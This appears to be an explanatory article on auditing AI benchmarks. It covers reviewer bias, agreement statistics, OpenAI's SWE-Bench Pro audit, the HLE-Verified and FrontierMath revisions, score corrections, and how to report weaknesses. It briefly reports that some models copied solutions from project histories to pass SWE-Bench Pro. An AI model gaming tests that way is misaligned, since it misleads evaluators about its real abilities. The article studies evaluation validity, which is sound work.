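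*RITE* (2026), a test of how shopping agents handle faulty tools, takes the opposite view in a similar situation. Three people labeled each of 100 agent runs before they saw the automatic labels and the reasons for them. *RITE* treats those blind labels as the main result because the reasons could have influenced the reviewers' later judgments. Publishing results from both before and after reviewers see the reasons lets readers see how much the reasons changed those judgments.

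Asking reviewers how confident they are takes little effort and helps predict whether an item is valid. When Ebadian and colleagues' reviewers were highly confident in their blind choice, 90% of the items turned out to be valid, compared with 69% at medium confidence and 46% at low confidence, though that last group had only 13 items.

*Bias in the Loop* (2025) provides direct evidence that people are lenient with a model's suggestions. Annotators who corrected labels that a model had already filled in showed a weak tendency to report fewer errors than there were, which also saved them work. Their attitudes to AI influenced how they responded to the labels, but a bonus for the best performers made no meaningful difference. The task was simple and had an objective answer, so the effect could well be larger when people check a fluent explanation of a hard physics problem.

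Replacing human validators with models doesn't remove anchoring bias. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), seven of eight models shifted their scores when the prompt included an earlier score.

### Why high agreement can mean very little

Evaluators often report how often two reviewers agreed, but this figure is nearly always high when errors are rare, and it would be 100% for two reviewers who never flagged anything. Zheng and colleagues had two raters check 146 questions for fatal flaws. The raters agreed on 97.3% of them, because both saw no flaw in 141. They agreed on only one of the five questions that at least one of them flagged.

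Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement. It is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The raters gave 292 ratings, 6 of which were flags. Ratings paired at random would disagree 4.04% of the time, and the raters disagreed 2.74% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 2.74/4.04, or 0.32.

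Agreement scores vary with the statistic used. Gwet's AC1 also corrects for chance, but it stays high when nearly every rating is the same. *Thinking Like a Botanist* (2026), a test on plant images, used AC1 for that reason and reported 0.992. For Zheng and colleagues' ratings, AC1 is 0.97, while alpha is 0.32. In *MTBBench* (2025), a cancer-care test, ten experts rated 45 questions, and the reported agreement was 0.79 or 0.91 depending on the statistic.

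AC1 mostly measures whether raters agree that good questions are good. Alpha better reflects whether they agree on the bad ones, which matters more when the goal is to find invalid questions, but it is very unstable with only five flagged questions. Publishing the counts (141, 4 and 1 here) is simplest, because readers can use them to calculate whichever agreement statistic they prefer.

Zheng and colleagues also asked for scores from 1 to 5, and agreement on these was lower. Alpha was 0.02 for whether the reference answer was correct and −0.88 for ambiguity. Alpha is near −1 if one rater gives almost every question a 5 and the other gives almost every question a 4. The researchers attribute the low agreement to differences in calibration and scores bunched at the top of the scale, and they rely on the yes-or-no flag instead.

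Reviewers also sometimes disagree with themselves. Five specialists screened 5,205 candidate questions for *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025), a test of the mathematics of wireless communication. In 168 cases the same specialist scored a question more than once, and in 74 of them (44%) the scores differed. The difference may often have been a single point. Disagreement between specialists was concentrated near the threshold for accepting a question, where a single point decides the outcome.

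### How many reviewers, and how to settle a split

Suppose each reviewer catches 80% of invalid questions and wrongly flags 5% of valid ones, and their mistakes are independent. The table shows the rate an evaluator would report under four rules.

| A question counts as invalid if | Random sample, 6% truly invalid | Failures, 22% truly invalid |
|---|---|---|
| The only reviewer flags it | 9.5% | 21.5% |
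| Either of two reviewers flags it | 14.9% | 28.7% |
| Both of two reviewers flag it | 4.1% | 14.3% |
| At least two of three flag it | 6.1% | 20.3% |

A single reviewer does well on the failures only because their errors happen to cancel, and about one in five or six of the questions they flag is valid. On the random sample, where invalid questions are rare, half of the flagged questions are valid. Flagging a question when at least two of three reviewers consider it invalid comes closest overall. Two people can read every question and a third only those on which they disagree, which would be 11% of the random sample and 14% of the failures. Real reviewers share some mistakes, so the gain would be smaller in practice.

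Checking 200 random questions and 50 failures at FLAME's rate of 24 minutes per question would take two reviewers a combined 200 hours, and a third reviewer about 12. At $35 an hour, that comes to roughly $7,400, about 14 times FLAME's model fees. Checking a sample of a generated test can therefore cost more than generating all of it.

The third reviewer should also work blind. In *SATA-BENCH*, the third annotator read the first two decisions before ruling, and so could side with the more persuasive one. *EngTrace* (2025), an engineering test, was stricter. Fifteen experts labeled the steps of 300 model solutions and wrote a reason for each of the 1,042 "incorrect" labels. They then adjudicated the 255 steps they had disagreed on, without seeing who had said what. Each expert also labeled seven responses a second time to check their consistency.

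Ye and colleagues decided in advance how to settle disagreements among the experts. Experts voted only on questions in their own field, and abstentions did not count as votes. A verdict needed at least three votes and a two-thirds majority, and split questions went back to their authors. An answer without comment counted as a vote to keep the question, which seems too lenient because an answer that differs from the reference would be evidence against the question.

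When experts disagree about a label, reviewers shouldn't always force a decision. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests industrial quality analysis, and an agent must decide whether its data allow it to go on. Three experts checked decisions for the test and were unanimous on 26 of 30. In a wider set of decisions, the expert majority rejected the test's own label on 4 of the 20 marked "go" and 1 of the 40 marked "no go". In the "no go" case, a measure of instrument quality was 4.82 and the required value was 5. Two experts thought the gap was too small to forbid a rough analysis, and the third wouldn't decide. Further review wouldn't make that question clear, so "uncertain" is the accurate label.

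Deleting every disputed question also affects measured performance. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) compared ways of building reference labels for errors in medical text. One kept only the passages on which all the annotators agreed, and the others sent disputed errors to medical experts or fact checkers. The choice of method changed an automatic detector's measured performance, because a detector is penalized for finding a real error that is missing from the reference labels.

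Any repair also needs a new review. *OfficeTown*'s experts made 3,842 recommendations for changing its grading criteria, and the paper states that its later edits to tasks and criteria do not count as another round of human review.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro combined automatic screening with two separate reviews of the same tasks. The screening used the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests to flag 286 of the 731 programming tasks in the public part of the benchmark as possibly broken.

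For the agent review, Codex agents investigated each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and study how models had failed. A researcher then read the summaries and made the final decision. For the human review, five experienced software engineers were trained on the kinds of fault to look for, then examined each flagged task. They judged it from the prompt, the tests and the original fix before they could see the filter's analysis, and sent disagreements and low-confidence cases for further review.

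| | Tasks | Share of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Public test | 731 | 100% |
| Flagged by the filter | 286 | 39.1% |
| Broken, according to the agents and the researcher | 200 | 27.4% |
| Broken, according to the engineers | 249 | 34.1% |
| Never flagged, so not reviewed | 445 | 60.9% |

OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30% of the test's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the test. The fault can be as minor as in the task described in The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, where the prompt specifies one space but the hidden test requires two.

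The 27 to 34% range reflects two standards applied to the same tasks, not a margin of error. Much of the gap may come from tests that check too little, which cause false passes. This was the most common complaint for 9.4% of the whole test set (about 69 tasks) in the engineers' review and 4.1% (about 30) in the agents'. Without these tasks, the engineers' count of broken tasks is about 180 and the agents' is about 170. The subtraction is rough because engineers could give a task several labels, but it suggests that the two reviews largely agree about the tasks that cause false failures.

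The best model passed 80.3% of the test and failed 144 times, fewer than those 170 or so tasks. It must therefore have passed at least 26 or so tasks with faults that should cause correct work to be rejected. Some of those passes could be due to luck or good guesses about what the tests required. The Decoder also reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied the solutions from the projects' histories.

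OpenAI reports that the engineers' judgments overlapped with the fault categories the agents had assigned in 74% of cases. The Decoder writes that the two sides agreed in 74% of cases, which could be misread as agreement on whether a task is broken. On that question the engineers were harsher than the agents, and "not broken" wasn't their most common label for any of the 286 tasks. It is therefore a little odd that only 249 count as broken. Perhaps the engineers rated the faults in the other 37 as minor, or disagreed about what they were.

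The engineers judged none of the 286 tasks "not broken", but this result would be more convincing if they had also reviewed some tasks that the filter had passed. The design doesn't measure how often they would call an ordinary task broken. Ye and colleagues' experts wanted to change 5 easy questions, which suggests that the rate isn't zero.

The 445 unflagged tasks are the larger gap. The filter relied partly on failed attempts, so it was probably worst at spotting faults in tasks that models pass. Mixing a random sample of unflagged tasks in with the flagged ones would have shown how many faults the filter missed and how strict the engineers were. If engineers had read 60 unflagged tasks and found none broken, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit at about 5% of the 445, which is 22 tasks or 3 points on the overall estimate. *Thinking Like a Botanist* ran a similar check after its main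 review. A fourth expert, who didn't know the earlier verdicts, reviewed 500 images that nobody had flagged and found some error in 3.8% and a serious one in 0.2%.

### Questions that no reviewer can check

Some questions are too hard for any reviewer the evaluator can find. Ansari and colleagues left out 14 of the 70 CritPt problems for lack of people and expertise, and HLE-Verified's reviewers left more than a quarter of Humanity's Last Exam undecided. These tend to be the hardest questions, so a search for questions that models fail will pick them up.

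Keeping undecided questions by default favors those that few experts can judge. Under Ye and colleagues' rules, for example, a question with fewer than three votes and no objection stayed in the test. Dropping undecided questions from the sample before calculating the invalid rate is also a mistake. Suppose that of 50 reviewed failures, 11 are invalid, 30 are real and 9 are undecided. The invalid share is then between 22% and 40%, before accounting for sampling error. Leaving out the 9 gives 27%, but that assumes they are invalid no more often than the others, and in *Tampered ML* the items that all three strong models failed were the most likely to be invalid or ambiguous.

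Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, so if reviewers couldn't settle a question by solving it, it's worth trying to check the proposed answer instead. Few people could factor 2⁶⁷ − 1 by hand, but anyone can multiply 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 and see that the answer is right. A reviewer who can't follow a physics derivation may still be able to check the answer's units or test it on values for which the result is already known. These physics checks can show that an answer is wrong, but passing them doesn't prove that it's right.

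When no person can judge an answer, reviewers need another way to check it. A proof checker can do this for mathematics, leaving the reviewer to check only that the formal statement matches the prompt, and a test run can do it for programs. Ebadian and colleagues point out that reasoning alone can't settle some choices between experimental designs, and that it may be necessary to run both and compare the results. In their test, that could mean training models twice to check one item, which is worthwhile only if a lot depends on the result.

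Some questions, such as those about next year's harvest or an experiment still in progress, have no reference answer yet, but they will get one that doesn't depend on any reviewer's skill. The evaluator can store the target model's response with its date and grade it when the result arrives. The prompt has to specify which measurement or publication will decide the answer, because two agencies may publish different figures for the same harvest.

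## Correcting scores and reporting weaknesses

Invalid questions left in a test make it look harder than it is. An evaluator who estimates how many there are can correct the score. But the corrected score doesn't show which failures are real, so a list of weaknesses needs a further check.

### The ceiling and the corrected score

In the running example, the target fails 57 of the 60 invalid questions and 94 of the 940 valid ones, so its observed accuracy is 84.9%. A model that answered every valid question correctly but did no better on the invalid ones would score 94.3%. If e is the base error rate and g is the failure rate on invalid questions, this ceiling is

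1 − eg

Any model with the same g can therefore close less than two-thirds of the gap between the target's score and 100%.

The observed accuracy A combines the accuracy on valid questions with the credit that the target gets on invalid ones. Solving for the accuracy on valid questions gives

(A − e(1 − g)) / (1 − e)

In the example this is (0.849 − 0.003)/0.94, or 90%. The formula is the one from Yuan and colleagues' argument about rankings, with 1 − g in place of p.

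The corrected accuracy depends more on the base error rate e than on g. It is 90.3% if the evaluator wrongly assumes that the target fails every invalid question, and 87.1% if g is 50%. But it is 87.4% if e is 3%, and 99% if e is 15%. If reviewers find 12 invalid questions in a random sample of 200, the exact 95% interval for e is about 3 to 10%, so the corrected accuracy could be between 87 and 94%.

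Reviewing failures gives a tighter estimate for less work. If F is the share of questions the target fails and s is the invalid share of those failures, the accuracy on valid questions is

1 − (1 − s)F / (1 − e)

If reviewers read 50 of the 151 failures and find 19 invalid, the estimated accuracy is between about 88 and 92%. The formula still includes the base error rate, but it has little effect here.

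These figures describe the full set of 1,000 questions. If an evaluator publishes only the 151 failures as a test, 38% of its questions are invalid. A later model that also fails 95% of the invalid questions can score at most 64% on this test. If that model scores 45%, its accuracy on the valid questions is about 69%.

### Correcting for grading mistakes

An LLM judge can also mark responses wrongly when the question and its reference answer are sound. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for this with a formula from 1978 that statisticians use for imperfect screening tests:

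(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the share of responses the judge accepts, q₁ is the chance that it accepts a correct response, and q₀ is the chance that it rejects an incorrect one. With q₁ at 90% and q₀ at 70%, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 84%, and a model that is right 50% of the time scores 60%. The judge's errors therefore lower the stronger model's score and raise the weaker one's.

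An evaluator estimates q₀ and q₁ from responses that people have also graded. For a judge with these error rates and a raw score of 30%, Lee and colleagues calculate that about 200 such responses will give an interval narrower than ten percentage points. The correction becomes unstable when q₀ + q₁ is close to 1, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out, because the judge is then hardly better than chance.

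Reusing q₀ and q₁ for another model is valid only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on both models' responses. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, found large differences between models. They graded five models on 4,181 olympiad-level mathematics problems with two judges, the benchmark's original Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini. On the hardest of four tiers, Omni-Judge scored one model 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did and another 4 points higher. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first only under GPT-5 mini. Two mathematicians examined 100 disagreements over GPT-5's answers, set aside those caused by faulty questions, and found Omni-Judge wrong in 96.4% of the rest. The graded sample should therefore come from the target model's own responses to the hard questions.

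Before comparing the judges, Ballon and colleagues had a mathematician read all 4,428 problems of the original benchmark twice. They edited 647 and set aside 247 that no exact-answer judge could grade fairly. Some of these asked about a missing picture, and GPT-5 lost a mark for correctly asking to see it. Another asked for the smallest positive integer that appeared in none of the problems at a particular 2023 contest. GPT-5 got credit for giving the reference answer without being given the contest paper, though it had probably memorized the answer or guessed.

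### HLE-Verified

HLE-Verified, Zhai and colleagues' revision of Humanity's Last Exam, shows how much scores can change when people repair a test instead of correcting its scores with a formula.

In the first stage, outside experts judged each question, its answer and its worked solution. Several models also answered each question eight times, and software compared their answers with the reference. Internal experts then kept 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged. In the second stage, two independent teams proposed repairs to questions that seemed fixable, and models suggested others. The repairs were supposed to preserve what each question was meant to test. Internal experts chose the final versions, which produced 1,143 revised questions and left 689 uncertain.

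The table gives accuracy in percent on the text-only questions. "Revised" questions are those whose prompt or reference answer changed. For most models, the gain on all questions is about 26% of the gain on the revised ones, so roughly 26% of the text-only questions were revised. The last column is an estimate, based on that share, of each model's accuracy on the unchanged questions.

| Model | All questions, before and after | Revised questions, before and after | Unchanged questions (estimate) |
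|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 → 48.2 | 19.0 → 48.9 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 → 46.8 | 20.0 → 50.2 | 46 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 → 43.3 | 14.4 → 52.5 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 → 38.8 | 14.2 → 48.2 | 36 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 → 38.2 | 14.2 → 48.5 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 → 36.4 | 7.9 → 47.5 | 31 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 → 29.0 | 8.3 → 43.1 | 24 |

Zhai and colleagues summarize the gains as 7 to 10 points overall and 30 to 40 points on revised questions, although DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 11.5 points overall. The models' overall ranking stayed the same, much as it did on RankJudge.

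Accuracy before revision gives a rough estimate of g. The models failed 80 to 92% of the questions whose prompt or answer later changed, which is much closer to the 95% in the running example than to the 18% found on GSM8K. With e at 26% and g at 86% for GPT-5.2, its ceiling before revision was about 78%. About a third of GPT-5.2's failures were on questions that the experts later changed.

Zhai and colleagues also measured calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual success rate. On the revised questions, it fell from 63 to 28 for GPT-5.2 and from 83 to 47 for Grok. A wrong reference answer makes a model look overconfident when it is sure of a correct answer. The remaining errors are still large, so the models really were overconfident on many questions.

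### How far to trust the revised scores

Using models to help revise the questions could have raised the models' scores. Reviewers were more likely to notice a question if models agreed on an answer that differed from the reference. Once experts accept that answer, nearly every model gets the question right. Faulty questions on which the models all give different answers are harder to notice, so fewer of them would end up in the revised group.

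The table fits this explanation. Every model scores higher on revised questions than on unchanged ones, and the difference is largest for the weakest models. Grok scores 43% on revised questions and about 24% on unchanged ones, while Gemini scores 49% and 48%. The unchanged group also includes uncertain questions, some of them probably invalid, but these should lower the strong models' scores at least as much as Grok's.

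The revisions may also have made some questions easier. One question was about speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each word. The task was to give the expected acceptance rate when the same model plays both roles. The original answer was slightly below 1, because the two roles run different code on the graphics chip and rounding differs. The experts changed it to exactly 1, the theoretical value. If the question was about what an engineer would observe in a test run, the original answer was better, and the revised one requires less specialist knowledge.

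Other corrections are much less debatable. The reference answer to one geometry question was a general formula, but it gave wrong results for small cases that the reviewers could count directly.

Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and they scored Qwen models alongside competing ones. The results show no sign of favoritism. Qwen3-Max gained 8.2 points overall, and four of the other six models in the table gained more. A subtler bias is still possible if the models that helped with the repairs were related to the models being scored.

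The 668 unchanged questions are 27% of the exam, but the other 73% were not necessarily wrong. The reviewers kept a question unchanged only if they had positive evidence that it was valid, and many of the 1,143 revisions corrected only the worked solution, which the grader never uses. In computer science, 95% of the faults in the problem statements were notation or formatting errors, and some of these were probably harmless. The repair stage covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so humanities and engineering questions often ended up as uncertain because the reviewers had no reliable way to settle them.

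Other developers have started using the revised exam. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* reports a score of 54.9% on it. To interpret a score like this, readers need to know whether it includes the 689 uncertain questions.

### A second corrected benchmark

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had a similar share of errors. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Epoch AI, which publishes the benchmark, doesn't build language models, but OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

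Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath problems, and Epoch AI originally estimated that 7% had errors, a figure it cited in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. A later audit corrected 42% of the problems. If a model fails 85% of the faulty problems, the highest score it can get is 94% with the original error rate and 64% with the revised one. Some corrections may have been too minor to affect a model's answer, so the true maximum was probably higher than 64%. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch AI's posts, scores rose after the update and the rankings stayed broadly similar.

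An earlier repair shows how to limit the work of rescoring. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that Epoch AI found faults in two problems from the hardest tier in January 2026. Epoch AI regraded the stored answers to the problem that had a faulty grader. For the other, whose statement was wrong, it reran only the models that had scored above 10% on the tier. If a weaker model could have solved the corrected problem, its score could be about two points too low, since the tier has roughly 50 problems.

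### From failures to weaknesses

Evaluators usually group similar failures and describe what each group has in common, such as a tendency to get dates wrong. Huang and colleagues automated this in ProbeLLM. A model describes how each response differs from the reference answer, and software groups failures with similar questions and descriptions. Another model then summarizes each group from a few typical failures and a few borderline ones, each paired with the most similar question that the target model got right. The pairs help keep the summary from claiming too much.

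A repeated mistake by the generator can produce the same kind of group. Suppose a generator writes 12 questions like "How many days are there between 3 March and 10 March?", each with different dates, and counts neither end date. Its reference answers are all one less than the target's. The descriptions of the errors match almost perfectly, and the summary lists off-by-one errors in date arithmetic as a weakness of the target. But all 12 disagreements come from one unstated convention, and the target may be excellent with dates.

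ProbeLLM's search can add to this problem because part of it varies a question by changing details such as names, which usually leaves an unstated convention in place. The item-response audit found a similar effect in existing benchmarks, where a mistake in a source dataset could reappear in many generated variants. For the four models that Huang and colleagues examined in detail, the groups averaged 11 to 14 questions, so one bad convention could easily affect every question in a group.

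The invalid share of all failures is therefore a poor estimate of the share in any particular group. In the running example, 38% of the failures are invalid. If the invalid questions were scattered at random, all the questions in a group of 12 would be invalid about once in 100,000 times. When the questions share a convention, this can happen every time the generator writes about the topic.

Each group therefore needs its own confirmed valid failures. Reviewers can read five failures chosen at random from the group. If at least half of the group were invalid, all five would be valid at most about 3% of the time. The evaluator can also add the suspected convention to the prompts, for example "counting neither the first nor the last day", and ask the target again. If the failures disappear, the original prompts were probably ambiguous.

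The evaluator should then test the target on new questions about the same topic, with answers from a different method. The original group can't show how often the target fails, because it contains only questions the target missed. A target that missed all 12 questions in a group might miss only 15% of new ones.

Even when every failure in a group is valid, a report can misdescribe the weakness they share. Apple researchers attributed failures on river-crossing puzzles to growing puzzle size, but Gemini 2.5 Pro later did worse with five pairs in a three-seat boat than with 100 pairs in a four-seat one. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suspect that the hard puzzles are those with very few legal solutions. If so, new questions testing this weakness would need to have few solutions, and adding more pairs wouldn't help.

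Finding the first mistake in each response can narrow down the cause of a failure. In the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, which takes 255 moves, Shojaee and colleagues found that models typically made their first wrong move around move 40, long before they could reach their output limit.

### Errors in both directions

Impossible tasks can limit scores enough to hide a dangerous capability. Suppose a developer's policy requires extra safeguards once a model scores 80% on a test of hacking skills. If 27% of the tasks are impossible and models fail 90% of those, the highest achievable score is about 76%, so no model would trigger the safeguards, however skilled it was. The developer could then use the low score in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to release. OpenAI names distorted safety cases as one of the dangers of flawed tests.

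Tests that check too little, like some in SWE-Bench Pro, raise scores instead. If the tests for 9% of the tasks accept any plausible attempt, a model that can complete 70% of the tasks will score about 73%. Someone who relies on that score may give the model work it can't finish.

The two kinds of error can also cancel out in a score. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 tasks are impossible and another 50 accept anything. A model that can complete half of the sound tasks will score 50%, the same as on a perfect test. But the list of failures will include 50 false ones, and the 50 lenient tasks will hide about 25 real failures.

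The right treatment of undecided questions depends on the purpose of the test. When an evaluator claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability, it is safer to treat the undecided questions the model failed as invalid, because this gives the model a higher corrected score. When the evaluator claims that the model has a weakness, only confirmed failures should count.

False weaknesses can also affect training. Huang and colleagues trained models on the failures that ProbeLLM had found, and scores on error-prone questions improved. Scores on the existing benchmarks stayed stable, so there was no sign of wider damage. But a better score on similar questions doesn't prove that the original weakness was real. If the training and test questions share a wrong convention, a model can raise its score by learning that convention.

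### What a report should state

Someone who reads a list of weaknesses needs the following information to judge it.

- The generator and the source of its reference answers, including whether the generator is related to the target or to any model that checked the questions.
- The selection rule, with the number of questions written, the number of attempts per question, and what counted as a failure.
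- The base error rate, from a random sample of all the questions before any filtering, with the sample size and an interval.
- The invalid share of failures, from a separate sample, with the number of undecided questions.
- The review method, including who the reviewers were, what they saw before giving their own answer, and how they settled disagreements.
- The questions removed at each step, with an estimate of how many were valid.

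For each weakness, the report should also give the number of confirmed failures and the failure rate on new questions. A report on the running example might read like this, with invented details:

> Model G wrote 1,000 questions on arithmetic and dates and computed the answers with Python. Model T, from another developer, answered each question once and missed 151 (84.9% correct). Two reviewers solved each sampled question before seeing its reference answer, and a third settled disagreements without seeing the earlier verdicts. In a random sample of 200 questions, 12 were invalid (6%, interval 3 to 10%). An LLM judge from a third developer removed 48 of the 151 failures. Reviewers read 24 of these and found 7 real failures, so the judge probably removed about 14 real failures in all. They also read 50 of the remaining 103 failures and found 11 invalid (22%, interval 12 to 36%) and none undecided.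 Model T's estimated accuracy on valid questions is 90% (range roughly 89 to 91%). The evaluators removed a group of 12 failures that came from an unstated rule for counting days, along with the 5 other invalid questions that the reviewers had found. The final list has 86 failures, of which about 6 are probably still invalid. One weakness is confirmed: Model T makes mistakes when a calculation crosses the end of February in a leap year. Reviewers accepted all five failures of this kind that they checked, and Model T missed 18 of 40 new questions of the same kind, compared with 2 of 40 similar questions about other months.
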